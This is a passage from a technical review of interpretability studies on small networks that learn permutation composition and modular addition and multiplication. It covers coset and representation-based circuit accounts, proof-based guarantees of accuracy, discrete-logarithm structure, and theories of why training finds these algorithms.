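The 25 tests are simply related to the standard representation. Each test corresponds to a coset, the set of permutations that put a given object in a given place. Two permutations share one of these cosets for each place where they agree. If all the tests are equally strong, a candidate's logit therefore rises with the number of places where it matches the correct answer.

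GCR leads to the same count. The standard character of abc⁻¹ is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The number of objects left in place equals the number of positions where ab and c agree. When the correct answer is 5 2 1 3 4, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate | Cosets shared with the answer | Standard character |
|---|---|---|
| 5 2 1 3 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 2 1 4 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 2 3 4 1 | 2 | 1 |
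| 5 1 2 4 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 5 3 4 1 | 0 | −1 |

The two columns always differ by one, and adding the same number to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the probabilities. An ideal coset circuit and an ideal GCR network would therefore have equivalent outputs, so no measurement of the logits could tell them apart. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this equivalence for any family of subgroups whose cosets involve only one representation besides the trivial one.

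Real coset neurons vary in strength, since the sum in the worked example ranges from −8 to 8. If all 25 tests used those values, with a pair of neurons for each and equal output weights, the standard character would explain only about 53% of the variance in the logits. The modest fits that Chughtai's team found in most of their S5 networks are therefore unsurprising for a coset circuit, but they don't rule out GCR, which could also fit imperfectly if the network multiplied matrices imprecisely.

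The weights are ambiguous for a related reason. A list of numbers that depends only on which object is in first place has five values, and subtracting their average leaves a combination of entries of the standard matrices. All 25 cosets together give 16 independent patterns of this kind, and the sign adds one more, so an embedding made entirely of coset values can have the same 17 patterns as one that stores matrices. The ablations are also ambiguous, because removing the standard representation from the neurons also removes the information about these cosets.

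### What favours the cosets

Single neurons provide better evidence. An arbitrary mixture of the 16 standard matrix entries would usually have a different value for each of the 120 permutations. GCR does not explain why a neuron would have only five or six values, arranged by coset, yet Stander and colleagues found this kind of pattern in nearly every neuron. Apart from the sign neurons, they found no stored matrices in the embeddings and no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer.

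The output weights also support the coset reading. Their average correlation was 0.81 between neurons associated with the same coset, but close to zero between neurons that used related subgroups and different cosets, even though such neurons often share a representation. The network seems to group its neurons by coset, with the shared representation as a side effect.

The two descriptions also divide the circuits differently, since S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. One kind of subgroup has ten elements and the same structure as the symmetries of a pentagon. A yes-or-no test for membership in such a subgroup draws equally on two 5 × 5 representations. In trained networks, the neurons for this kind of subgroup used one representation or the other, depending on the run. These would be different circuits under GCR, but Stander and colleagues found that they behaved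 identically.

The coset account does not explain why a neuron for such a subgroup settles on a single representation when its cosets allow a mixture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved that training leads neurons to a single representation in a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs.

Stander and colleagues concluded that even in a setting as simple as group arithmetic, it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation. They needed considerable effort just to understand why their account differed from the earlier one, and became confident in their own only after the experiments that broke the circuit. Chughtai's team does not appear to have published a reply. The disagreement was friendly. Chughtai discussed the project with Stander's team during the work, and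 Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

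## Testing the explanations by proof

Altering the networks could not settle whether they use matrices or cosets. A stricter test is to turn an explanation into a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy.

### How the test works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Gross's background was partly in software verification. According to AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), he had been on a team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol behind secure web pages.

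Running a small network on every input proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. At the other extreme, anyone can prove that its accuracy is at least zero without looking at the network. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high minimum accuracy with much less work than trying every input.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving larger numbers more attention and copying whatever they attend to. Each network has about 16.8 million possible inputs. The table compares three of the team's 102 proof strategies.

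| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's three internal paths separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees weaken because no explanation matches a trained network perfectly. Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof must assume that the unexplained part does as much harm as possible. If several parts of the network each contain a little noise, the proof must also assume that all the errors push towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues identified this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

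### Vectors that only change places

Wu and colleagues applied the test to permutations of five objects. They trained 100 networks with the design used in the two earlier studies and found a structure that both earlier teams had missed.

The structure is easiest to picture with three objects. The 2 × 2 matrices that represent their permutations rotate or reflect the plane. Each matrix moves an equilateral triangle centred on the origin onto itself, so the corners only change places. Similarly, the matrices in the standard representation of S5 permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set, after the symbol ρ for a representation.

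The proposed circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, b and b′, from the set. For the inputs x and y, the neuron adds this amount to the logit of a candidate z:

−(b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The vector a is the same for every neuron in the circuit.

With five vectors there are 25 neurons, which correspond to the 25 tests in the coset circuit. The earlier example neuron had the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for its left input and their negatives for its right input. In a ρ-set circuit, those values are the products of a with the five vectors, and all 25 neurons use the same five.

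Sharing the values simplifies the whole circuit, which needs only one neuron per test and no second set with opposite signs. The input sums for any candidate's five placements add up to zero, so if one is negative, another must be positive. In the earlier example, the correct product was 5 2 1 3 4. The wrong candidate 5 2 1 4 3 puts object 4 in fourth place and object 3 in fifth, and the neurons for those two tests have input sums of −4 and 4. Only the second neuron fires, and it lowers the candidate's logit by 4.

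With these values, the right answer scores 2 more than the highest-scoring wrong answer. Changing the question only changes which neuron performs which function, so this margin is the same for all 14,400 questions. Running an ideal version of the circuit on a single question is therefore enough to prove that it works on all of them.

This also explains why Stander's networks improved when the absolute value replaced the ReLU. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 terms cancel when summed over a candidate's placements, leaving only the |x|/2 terms, so replacing ReLU(x) with |x| doubles every deduction.

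### What the earlier accounts had right

Chughtai's team was right that each neuron uses a single representation, and Stander's team was right that its values are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights for one input fit the ρ-set pattern if and only if both statements are true.

Neither property implies the other. The standard character comes from a single representation, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. A list of values that is constant on cosets can mix several representations.

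Neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. GCR did not explain how the ReLU multiplies matrices. The coset account did not specify what values the neurons should have, or how strongly the output weights should favour one candidate over another. It also left out the constants that the networks add to their logits, which turned out to be large.

The new account may explain why Chughtai's networks learned the standard representation more often than the other 4 × 4 one. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The 6 × 6 representation, which none of the networks learned, would need 400.

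He and colleagues found a different pattern in very wide networks whose neurons square their inputs. On permutations of four objects, representations with larger matrices were more common, apparently because they start with a larger share of the random weights. Width may explain the difference, since using fewer neurons matters little in a very wide network.

### The guarantees

To prove a network's accuracy, Wu and colleagues build an ideal network that follows the explanation. They calculate how far the right answer's logit exceeds the others in the ideal network, then work out the most that the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the first number is larger than the second, the real network must give the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of questions that meet this condition. A false explanation can lower this figure but cannot raise it above the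 true accuracy.

For 45% of the 100 networks, the ρ-set proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question. The gap should widen for larger groups, because the time to try every question grows with the cube of the number of elements, while the time for the proof grows with its square. These times exclude finding the vectors in each network. The team automated this step, ran it several times per network and kept the result that gave the best guarantee.

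The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because the results split into two clusters, one near 100% and one at 0%. Many of the networks in the second cluster did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, and these networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights. In others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing. Altogether, 45% of the networks had at least one of these faults. The average guarantee for the rest was 91.7%.

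The proof based on cosets gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network, even when the team retrained the networks without the added constants. The ideal coset networks gave the right answers, but their possible difference from the real networks was always larger than the right answer's lead over the others. Wu and colleagues do not describe a separate proof for GCR. If an account leaves the ReLU step unexplained, a proof based on it has no obvious way to avoid running that step on every question.

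A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account. Wu's team translated the account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. All the networks they examined had both the coset pattern and the single-representation pattern. The failed proofs still revealed differences between these networks that the two patterns had not shown.

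A high guarantee is strong evidence that a description accounts for a network's answers, but it doesn't rule out other descriptions that would do as well. For example, one can describe the ρ-set circuit with matrices, as in the formula above, or as 25 tests of where objects end up. Wu and colleagues add a geometric version, in which the circuit finds a flat boundary between the identity matrix and all the other matrices. A proof based on any of these descriptions could use the same ideal network and reach the same guarantee.

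The results also cover only a few groups and only accuracy. For the even permutations of five objects, 78% of the networks did not fit the explanation. The team tried to prove a useful limit on the loss but did not succeed.

### The hidden layer as an integral

The pizza account had a similar gap. Zhong and colleagues had shown that the hidden layer doubles the midpoint's angle, but only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues wanted to know how the neurons do this, and whether they could prove a limit on the layer's error without running it on every input.

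Each neuron receives a weighted sum of the midpoint's two coordinates. With w defined as before, such a sum has the form

cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

where the angle φ differs from neuron to neuron. The team then looked at the output weights and found that a neuron's weight for the answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ). The angle in the output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in the input. On one circle of their main network, the neurons' angles were also spread fairly evenly, about 3 degrees apart on average.

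The contributions of all these neurons add up like thin strips under a curve. Each neuron supplies one strip. Its angle φ sets the strip's position, the size of its weights sets the width, and the height is ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ). As the number of neurons grows, the total area approaches an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), over one full turn of φ

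To see why, let θ = φ + w(a+b)/2. The first factor becomes ReLU(cos θ) and the second becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)), which expands into

cos 2θ · cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ · sin(w(a+b−c))

ReLU(cos θ) is symmetric about zero, so the sine term cancels. It is positive only between −90 and 90 degrees, and the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over that range is ⅔.

The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron on the circle. If it is negative, the ReLU passes the opposite half of the curve, which has the same area, so only the factor's absolute value matters. Multiplying the integral by |cos(w(a−b)/2)| gives the pizza formula, apart from the constant ⅔.

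The earlier recipe, with |x| − |y| and its diagonal counterpart, is the same sum with just eight strips, 45 degrees apart. That explains why 1 + 3 came out at 117 degrees instead of 120 on the 12-hour face. With many evenly spaced neurons, the error is much smaller.

### How close the strips come

Yip and colleagues used the curve's slope to calculate an upper limit on the error. The curve is never steeper than a slope of 2, so moving away from the point where a neuron samples it changes the height by at most twice the distance moved. Adding up these maximum errors for all the strips gives a limit that holds for every a, b and c. The team also allowed for output angles that were not exactly double the input angles. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers.

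For the four main frequencies of one network, the table compares this limit with the error they measured by trying every input. Both are percentages of the integral's average size, so a limit of 100% would be no better than assuming the integral is zero.

| Frequency | Measured error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The integral describes the neurons' behaviour very well, but the proof is much weaker than the measurements. One reason is that the strips are too dense in some places and too sparse in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the team did not know how to account for the cancellation efficiently.

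The limits also do not guarantee the network's accuracy, because they cover only the part of the hidden layer that comes from absolute values, at each neuron's main frequency. The team left a complete limit on the logits, including the smaller contributions, for future work.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from neurons dominated by a constant. These 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total. For 82% of those frequencies, the measured errors were below 0.1, compared with 0.85 if the integral is assumed to be zero. The median proven limit on the error for that 82% was 0.40. The integral therefore describes most of the circles in these 100 networks, but the other 51 networks did not qualify for this check.

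Wu and colleagues suspect that integration may also explain their networks with missing pairs of vectors. Such a network might approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, but they did not prove this.

### Later extensions

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) extends the idea of averaging over many neurons to networks whose neurons have separate random shifts for the two inputs, as in the torus networks described earlier. It proves that such a network gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof applies to weights chosen by formula, so it doesn't show that training produces them.

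*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that the unwanted terms can cancel in a finite network even if the shifts are not perfectly uniform. Its trained networks also kept working perfectly when various other functions replaced the ReLU. The paper attributes this to the absolute-value part of the ReLU, which treats positive and negative inputs alike.

Proofs for larger networks are much harder, partly because researchers have had to write one by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method that turns a crosscoder's description of a network into a proof. A crosscoder describes the activity in several layers of a network using one shared set of features. On language models trained to write simple stories, the method gave meaningful limits for individual hidden layers, but the errors were too large for a useful guarantee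 about a whole model.

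## Changing the coordinates: how multiplication became readable

Each explanation so far began with coordinates in which the network's numbers formed a clear pattern. For modular addition, the Fourier transform provided those coordinates. Networks also learn modular multiplication, but the same transform showed no clear pattern at first.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers much like Nanda's on arithmetic modulo 97. The embedding had a few strong frequencies after training on addition, but after training on multiplication it had all frequencies at about equal strength, mostly as cosines. For multiplication, the share of frequencies more than half as strong as the strongest one stayed at 100%, even while the network learned to answer unseen questions. The researchers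 did not try to work out the full method, but the result suggested that networks multiply in a different and less interpretable way than they add.

Another of their experiments suggested the opposite. They took a transformer trained on addition, froze everything except the embedding and output weights, and retrained those on multiplication. The network learned multiplication, and a network trained on multiplication could learn addition in the same way. Freezing the embedding instead made learning harder. The two tasks seemed to need different representations of the numbers but perhaps the same calculation. This is weak evidence, because a transformer trained on subtraction and then frozen in the same way could not even relearn subtraction.

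### The discrete logarithm

Starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3, modulo 7, gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once before the sequence repeats. A number's discrete logarithm is the number of multiplications needed to reach it.

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply two numbers, one adds their logarithms modulo 6, since the sequence repeats after six steps. For example, 4 and 5 happen to have the logarithms 4 and 5. These add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

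Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition on another circle, with six positions instead of seven. The same works for any prime p, with p−1 positions. Zero has no place on the circle because no power of 3 gives 0 modulo 7. The powers of the base must reach every nonzero number, so 2 doesn't work here because its powers modulo 7 are only 1, 2 and 4. If several bases work, choosing a different one renumbers the frequencies but doesn't change how many waves a network uses.

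A regular wave on the new circle looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order. The wave of frequency 1 has the values 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½ in the order of the table above. In order from 1 to 6, the values are 1, −½, ½, −½, ½, −1.

Suppose an embedding places the numbers from 1 to p−1 on a circle according to their logarithms and puts 0 at the centre. By a result from number theory, its ordinary Fourier transform then has the same strength at every frequency from 1 upwards. The transform contains only cosines if the circle's own frequency is even, and only sines if it is odd. A few circles with mostly even frequencies would therefore produce the pattern that Furuta's team found. The team did not measure frequencies in logarithmic order, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed for their networks.

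### What the new order revealed

In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), Doshi, He and colleagues used the discrete logarithm to write down weights for a network that multiplies modulo p. The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. These neurons are the simple ones that McCracken and colleagues later described for addition, with a, b and c replaced by their logarithms and p replaced by p−1. A separate neuron handles zero.

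Doshi and colleagues also trained networks of this design modulo 97. During training, the weights of most neurons became strongly periodic when put in logarithmic order, much like the weights the team had derived.

In the same year, *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) reported the same hidden order outside neural networks, in kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. The researchers repeatedly adjusted how much weight each input feature had in the comparison. The adjustments form a table with a row and a column for each input symbol. For addition modulo 61, the table had diagonal stripes. For multiplication, its structure was "not at all obvious" until the researchers sorted the rows and columns by discrete logarithm, which produced the same kind of stripes. Small neural networks gave similar results.

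Mallinar and colleagues then supplied the structure in advance by transforming a network's inputs with random striped tables, arranged in logarithmic order for multiplication. Trained on 17.5% of the questions, these networks reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given the bare symbols had not done so after 3,000. The logarithmic order helps a network learn multiplication, but this experiment can't show that an ordinary trained network depends on it.

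### The Discrete-Log Clock

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) examined a transformer that learned multiplication modulo 113, excluding zero. It had the same design and training settings as Nanda's and was trained on 30% of the 12,544 questions. The network memorised those questions within about 500 epochs and learned to generalise between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

Nguyen measured the same network in both orders, using 3 as the base of the logarithm.

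| Measurement | Ordinary order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons dominated by one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The concentration measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when very few dominate. A neuron counts as dominated by one frequency if that frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Maps of the neurons' activity for every pair of inputs also changed from apparent noise to diagonal stripes, as expected if the activity depends on the sum of the two logarithms.

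Nguyen found the same sparse pattern for ten prime moduli between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. At modulus 113, it appeared for about 80% of the random starting points. Nguyen does not explain what the other networks did. Doshi's team had already applied the transform in logarithmic order two years earlier, although Nguyen writes that they had analysed multiplication only with the ordinary transform.

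These measurements are strong evidence that the logarithm gives the right coordinates for the embedding and the neurons, but weaker evidence for the full algorithm, because Nguyen reports no ablations. A simple ablation would be to delete frequency 47, the only odd one among the key frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. The numbers c and 113 − c are always half a circle apart in logarithmic order, so every even frequency gives them the same score, and only frequency 47 can give them different scores. If the proposed algorithm is right, the network without that frequency should be unable to choose between c and 113 − c, but still able to rule out many other answers.

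The evidence also does not fully support the name, because the clock and the pizza both use a few circles and neurons with a single frequency. Nguyen did not apply the measures Zhong and colleagues had introduced to tell the two apart.

### A controlled comparison

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) tested how much the order of the answers matters by changing only that order. The study used 60 two-layer transformers trained on multiplication, 20 for each of the moduli 59, 97 and 113. Sivasankar averaged each neuron's activity over all questions with the same answer, giving one number per answer. A score then measured how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency when the answers were in logarithmic, ordinary or random order.

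In all 60 networks, the score reached a fixed threshold first in logarithmic order. The same was true of 59 networks when the score had to stay above the threshold for 500 training steps. This comparison favours the logarithmic order, because even untrained networks score higher in it. Sivasankar therefore repeated the test, requiring the same rise above the untrained level in every order. The logarithmic order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each modulus.

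The other orders delayed the discovery of the structure more than they prevented it. At modulus 59, the score in ordinary order eventually reached the threshold in all 20 networks, though in 11 of them only after the network had generalised. Neurons that share a wave have related activity patterns however the answers are arranged, and the score picks up some of this. An earlier version of the paper included the claim that this structure causes the network to generalise, but Sivasankar has withdrawn it.

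### When some numbers have no inverse

Zero is the only number without an inverse when the modulus is prime, but a composite modulus has others. Modulo 15, for example, 3 has no inverse because 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so no later multiplication can recover whether the first number was 4 or 14. One circle of logarithms therefore cannot describe the multiplication table for a composite modulus. The missing inverses are also a problem for GCR, the matrix method proposed by Chughtai and colleagues, which needs an inverse for every candidate answer.

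In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied multiplication modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, one can multiply the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 separately. Each nonzero remainder has a discrete logarithm, which places it on a circle with 2, 4 or 10 positions. The numbers fall into eight classes according to which of their remainders are zero or, equivalently, their greatest common divisor with 165.

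Each class is a group with its own identity element. Modulo 15, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form such a class, and 6 is its identity. For example, 6 × 12 = 72, which is 12 modulo 15. Within this class, 3 is the inverse of 12, because 3 × 12 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15.

Chen and colleagues propose that the network first works out which class contains the product, then uses these local inverses to score the candidates in that class. For 4 × 3 modulo 15, the candidate 12 has the local inverse 3. Multiplying 4 × 3 by 3 gives 6, the local identity, so 12 gets the highest score. They call this the monoid extension of GCR. A monoid is like a group, except that its elements don't need inverses.

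The ordinary Fourier transform of their embedding was hard to interpret. After they grouped the numbers by class and ordered each class by its logarithms, a few frequencies explained most of the variance. The table gives the results for the five largest classes.

| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Key frequencies | Embedding variance explained | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
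| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |

The embedding results are most convincing for the large classes, where the network uses only a small share of the available frequencies. In the smallest class shown, it uses more than half. Related classes also seem to share frequencies. For instance, the classes for 3 and 5 use the same ones for the remainder modulo 11.

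The fit to the logits is weakest for the largest classes, where the researchers suspect that other mechanisms contribute. The fit also compares only candidates within the correct class, so it does not test how the network rules out the other classes. One attention head's weights followed the class boundaries, which suggests that the head helps rule out those classes. But networks without attention learned the task sooner and performed equally well, so attention cannot be essential for this.

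The same class structure appeared with other starting points and with the moduli 143 and 154. Chen's team describes its evidence as "only correlational" and leaves ablations to future work. The account covers only moduli not divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. Modulo 4, for example, the number 2 is alone in its class, and 2 × 2 = 0 is outside that class, so the class has no identity element.

### How the researchers knew which order to try

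Furuta's team measured the flat spectrum correctly, but a flat spectrum only shows that no small set of waves dominates when the numbers are in their ordinary order. For the formula a² + ab + b², their measure of strong frequencies also stayed unchanged during training, and that network never learned to generalise from 30% of the table. The measure therefore could not distinguish a network with a hidden general method from one that had found none. Failing to find structure in one set of coordinates is poor evidence that a computation is uninterpretable.

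The researchers who found the structure had a great advantage, however, because they knew that the networks were multiplying. Algebra textbooks explain how logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Chughtai's general 2023 account of groups had also pointed to these coordinates, since the irreducible representations of this group are waves in the logarithm. Someone without this knowledge would face more than 10¹⁸² possible orderings of the 112 numbers.

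Similar relabelling works for some other formulas. For example, ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so adding 1 to each input and to the result turns it into multiplication. Doshi's team conjectures that networks can learn any formula that becomes an addition after relabelling the two inputs and the result. Networks may also learn formulas that have no such relabelling. Furuta's networks learned a² + ab + b², which has no obvious one, when they had 80% of the table.

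Some signs of structure don't depend on the order of the numbers. Nguyen's embedding had an effective dimension of about 10, far below the maximum of 112, so an analyst who didn't know the task could have seen that the embedding was organised. In principle, the analyst could also have recovered the order from the network, because a circle of frequency 47 gives each of the 112 numbers its own position, and going round it gives them in order as successive powers of a suitable base. But the studies of multiplication took the order from algebra, so they don't show whether researchers could find the right coordinates for a task they did not already understand.

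## Why training finds these algorithms

The researchers who sorted the multiplication table by logarithms knew the task and could look up its algebra. That knowledge might have been enough to predict the algorithms before anyone looked inside a network. Since 2023, several papers have mathematically derived parts of these algorithms from the task, the network's design and the way training works.

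### Weights written by hand

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights for a network that adds modulo p. The network has one hidden layer and receives the two numbers as symbols, without their numerical values. Its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, which makes the algebra exact.

Each neuron adds a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency, with shifts s and t, like the simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues later found in trained networks. With A = w(a−s) and B = w(b−t), squaring the sum gives

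(cos A + cos B)² = cos² A + cos² B + 2·cos A·cos B

= 1 + ½·cos 2A + ½·cos 2B + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B)

Since A + B equals w(a+b−s−t), the term cos(A+B) is a wave in a + b. The neuron's output weight for the answer c is cos(w(c−s−t)). Multiplying these two waves gives ½·cos(w(a+b−c)), which is half the clock's logit, plus a wave that still contains the shifts s and t, as do all the other products. Gromov chose s and t at random for each neuron, so the waves that contain them largely cancel over many neurons, while the ½·cos(w(a+b−c)) terms add up.

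Gromov also trained networks of this kind modulo 97, with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Their weights became periodic, and the output shift was close to s + t in most neurons. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than the handwritten one to reach perfect accuracy, because training can tune the shifts to cancel better than random shifts do.

The recipe also works for formulas such as a² + b², with a² and b² inside the waves. Gromov had no weights for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* later supplied them using logarithms. Gromov also did not know how to predict which formulas a network would generalise on.

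Gromov cites the 2022 post by Nanda and Lieberum, so this was not an independent prediction of the algorithm. It also does not explain why training finds these weights rather than others that would work equally well.

### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, answer that question for networks with squaring neurons. They show that some weights solve the task without concentrating each neuron on one frequency, but that such weights have a smaller margin when the total size of the weights is held fixed. A network's margin on one input is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and its overall margin is the smallest of these over all inputs.

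An earlier theorem connects the maximum margin to training. If training minimises the loss plus a penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, the margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible margin as the penalty's strength approaches zero.

To see why a large margin favours a single frequency, consider one neuron's average contribution to the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. When its shifts line up, this is proportional to

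u₁·v₁·w₁ + u₂·v₂·w₂ + …

where u₁, v₁ and w₁ are the strengths of frequency 1 in the neuron's weights for a, b and c, and so on for the other frequencies. The sum of the squares of all these strengths is limited. A neuron with strengths of 1 at a single frequency contributes 1. If it divides the same total equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and the contribution falls to 2 × 0.71³, or 0.71. Spread over ten frequencies, it would be only 0.32. Every neuron in a network with the largest margin therefore has just one frequency, and its output shift is the sum of its input shifts.

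But the network as a whole has to use every frequency. In the earlier example with seven numbers, frequency 1 alone gave a margin of 0.38. Splitting the same total weight between frequencies 1 and 2 gives 0.80, and splitting it among all three gives 1.17. Only the full set gives every wrong answer the same score. If any frequency is missing, some wrong answer scores above the average of the others, which reduces the margin.

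Morwani and colleagues proved this for networks with at least 4(p−1) neurons, which is 448 for a modulus of 113. They measured the total size of the weights by adding the cubes of the neurons' sizes, so dividing one neuron's contribution among several doesn't change the total. Ordinary weight decay adds squares, which would favour a few large neurons when the neurons square their inputs. A network they trained with the cubic penalty approached the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency.

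The theorem fits the individual neurons in earlier studies better than it fits the networks as a whole. Most of those networks used only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found one exception, the design that Morwani and colleagues analysed, which has one hidden layer and no separate embedding.

### A contest inside each neuron

A theorem about the best possible network doesn't show that training will find that network. In February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* examined the training process. The researchers trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons to add two numbers modulo 23, using the same input weights for both numbers, so s and t were equal. Each neuron ended up with one frequency and an output shift twice its input shift, the same doubling that Yip and colleagues had found.

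To explain this, they analysed squaring neurons that start with very small random weights. Such a network initially gives all answers almost the same probability. Under these conditions the neurons barely affect one another, and the frequencies inside each neuron also grow separately. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the strength of the input wave, β the strength of the output wave, and D the angle by which the output shift differs from twice the input shift. The strengths then change at approximately these rates:

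rate of change of α = 2p · α · β · cos D

rate of change of β = p · α² · cos D

Meanwhile, training turns the waves so that D moves towards zero. If two frequencies start with equal strengths but one is misaligned by 10 degrees and the other by 80, the first initially grows 5.7 times as fast. Doubling both strengths also doubles the percentage rate at which they grow, so a small early lead becomes overwhelming. The paper proves that if all frequencies start equally strong, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability. It compares the random starting values to lottery tickets.

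This explains why networks that differ only in their starting weights can end up with different frequencies, which Nanda could not explain. It doesn't explain why a whole network uses so few. If the frequency of each of Nanda's 512 neurons were chosen independently and uniformly at random from the 56 available, a given frequency would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being missing. Yet his network made little use of 51 of them. Something must link the neurons in such networks. The embedding they share is an obvious candidate, but analyzing the neurons separately cannot test this.

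### How many neurons cancel the noise

Using the same input weights for both numbers makes s equal t, which also removes the shifts from two of the unwanted waves in Gromov's calculation, one in 2a−c and one in 2b−c. Each is half as strong as the useful wave. Changing the shifts cannot cancel these two waves, so they raise the network's scores for two wrong answers, 2a and 2b.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer is 1 and the false peaks are at 6 and 3. If every frequency is present and the shifts are balanced, the paper's formula gives relative scores of 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for each false peak and −1 for the other four candidates. The right answer always has the highest score, and larger weights can bring its probability as close to 1 as required.

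The researchers call this majority voting, because a single neuron gives a biased signal but many different neurons together give a reliable one. They tested the effect of variety by building networks of 128 equally strong neurons for arithmetic modulo 23. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, and less than a trillionth with all eleven. Variety in the shifts also mattered. When they used all eleven frequencies but restricted the shifts to one fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.1 from blind guessing.

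### Square waves in ReLU networks

Squaring neurons make the proofs easier, but most networks in earlier studies used the ReLU. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found that the ReLU mostly preserves a neuron's single frequency but adds traces of others. In the input weights, these traces appear at odd multiples of the main frequency, such as three and five times.

A square wave, which jumps between a high and a low level, consists of a cosine plus weaker waves at odd multiples of its frequency. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found input weights very close to this shape in networks of 256 ReLU neurons trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Intermediate values occurred only near the jumps. In the neurons with clear waves, the output shift still matched the sum of the input shifts almost exactly. The main frequencies were spread roughly evenly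 over all 48 possible frequencies.

Swaroop also built networks by hand to compare the two shapes. The table gives their average accuracy with 128 neurons and cosines in the output weights.

| Shape of the input weights | ReLU neurons | Squaring neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 74.8% | 99.97% |
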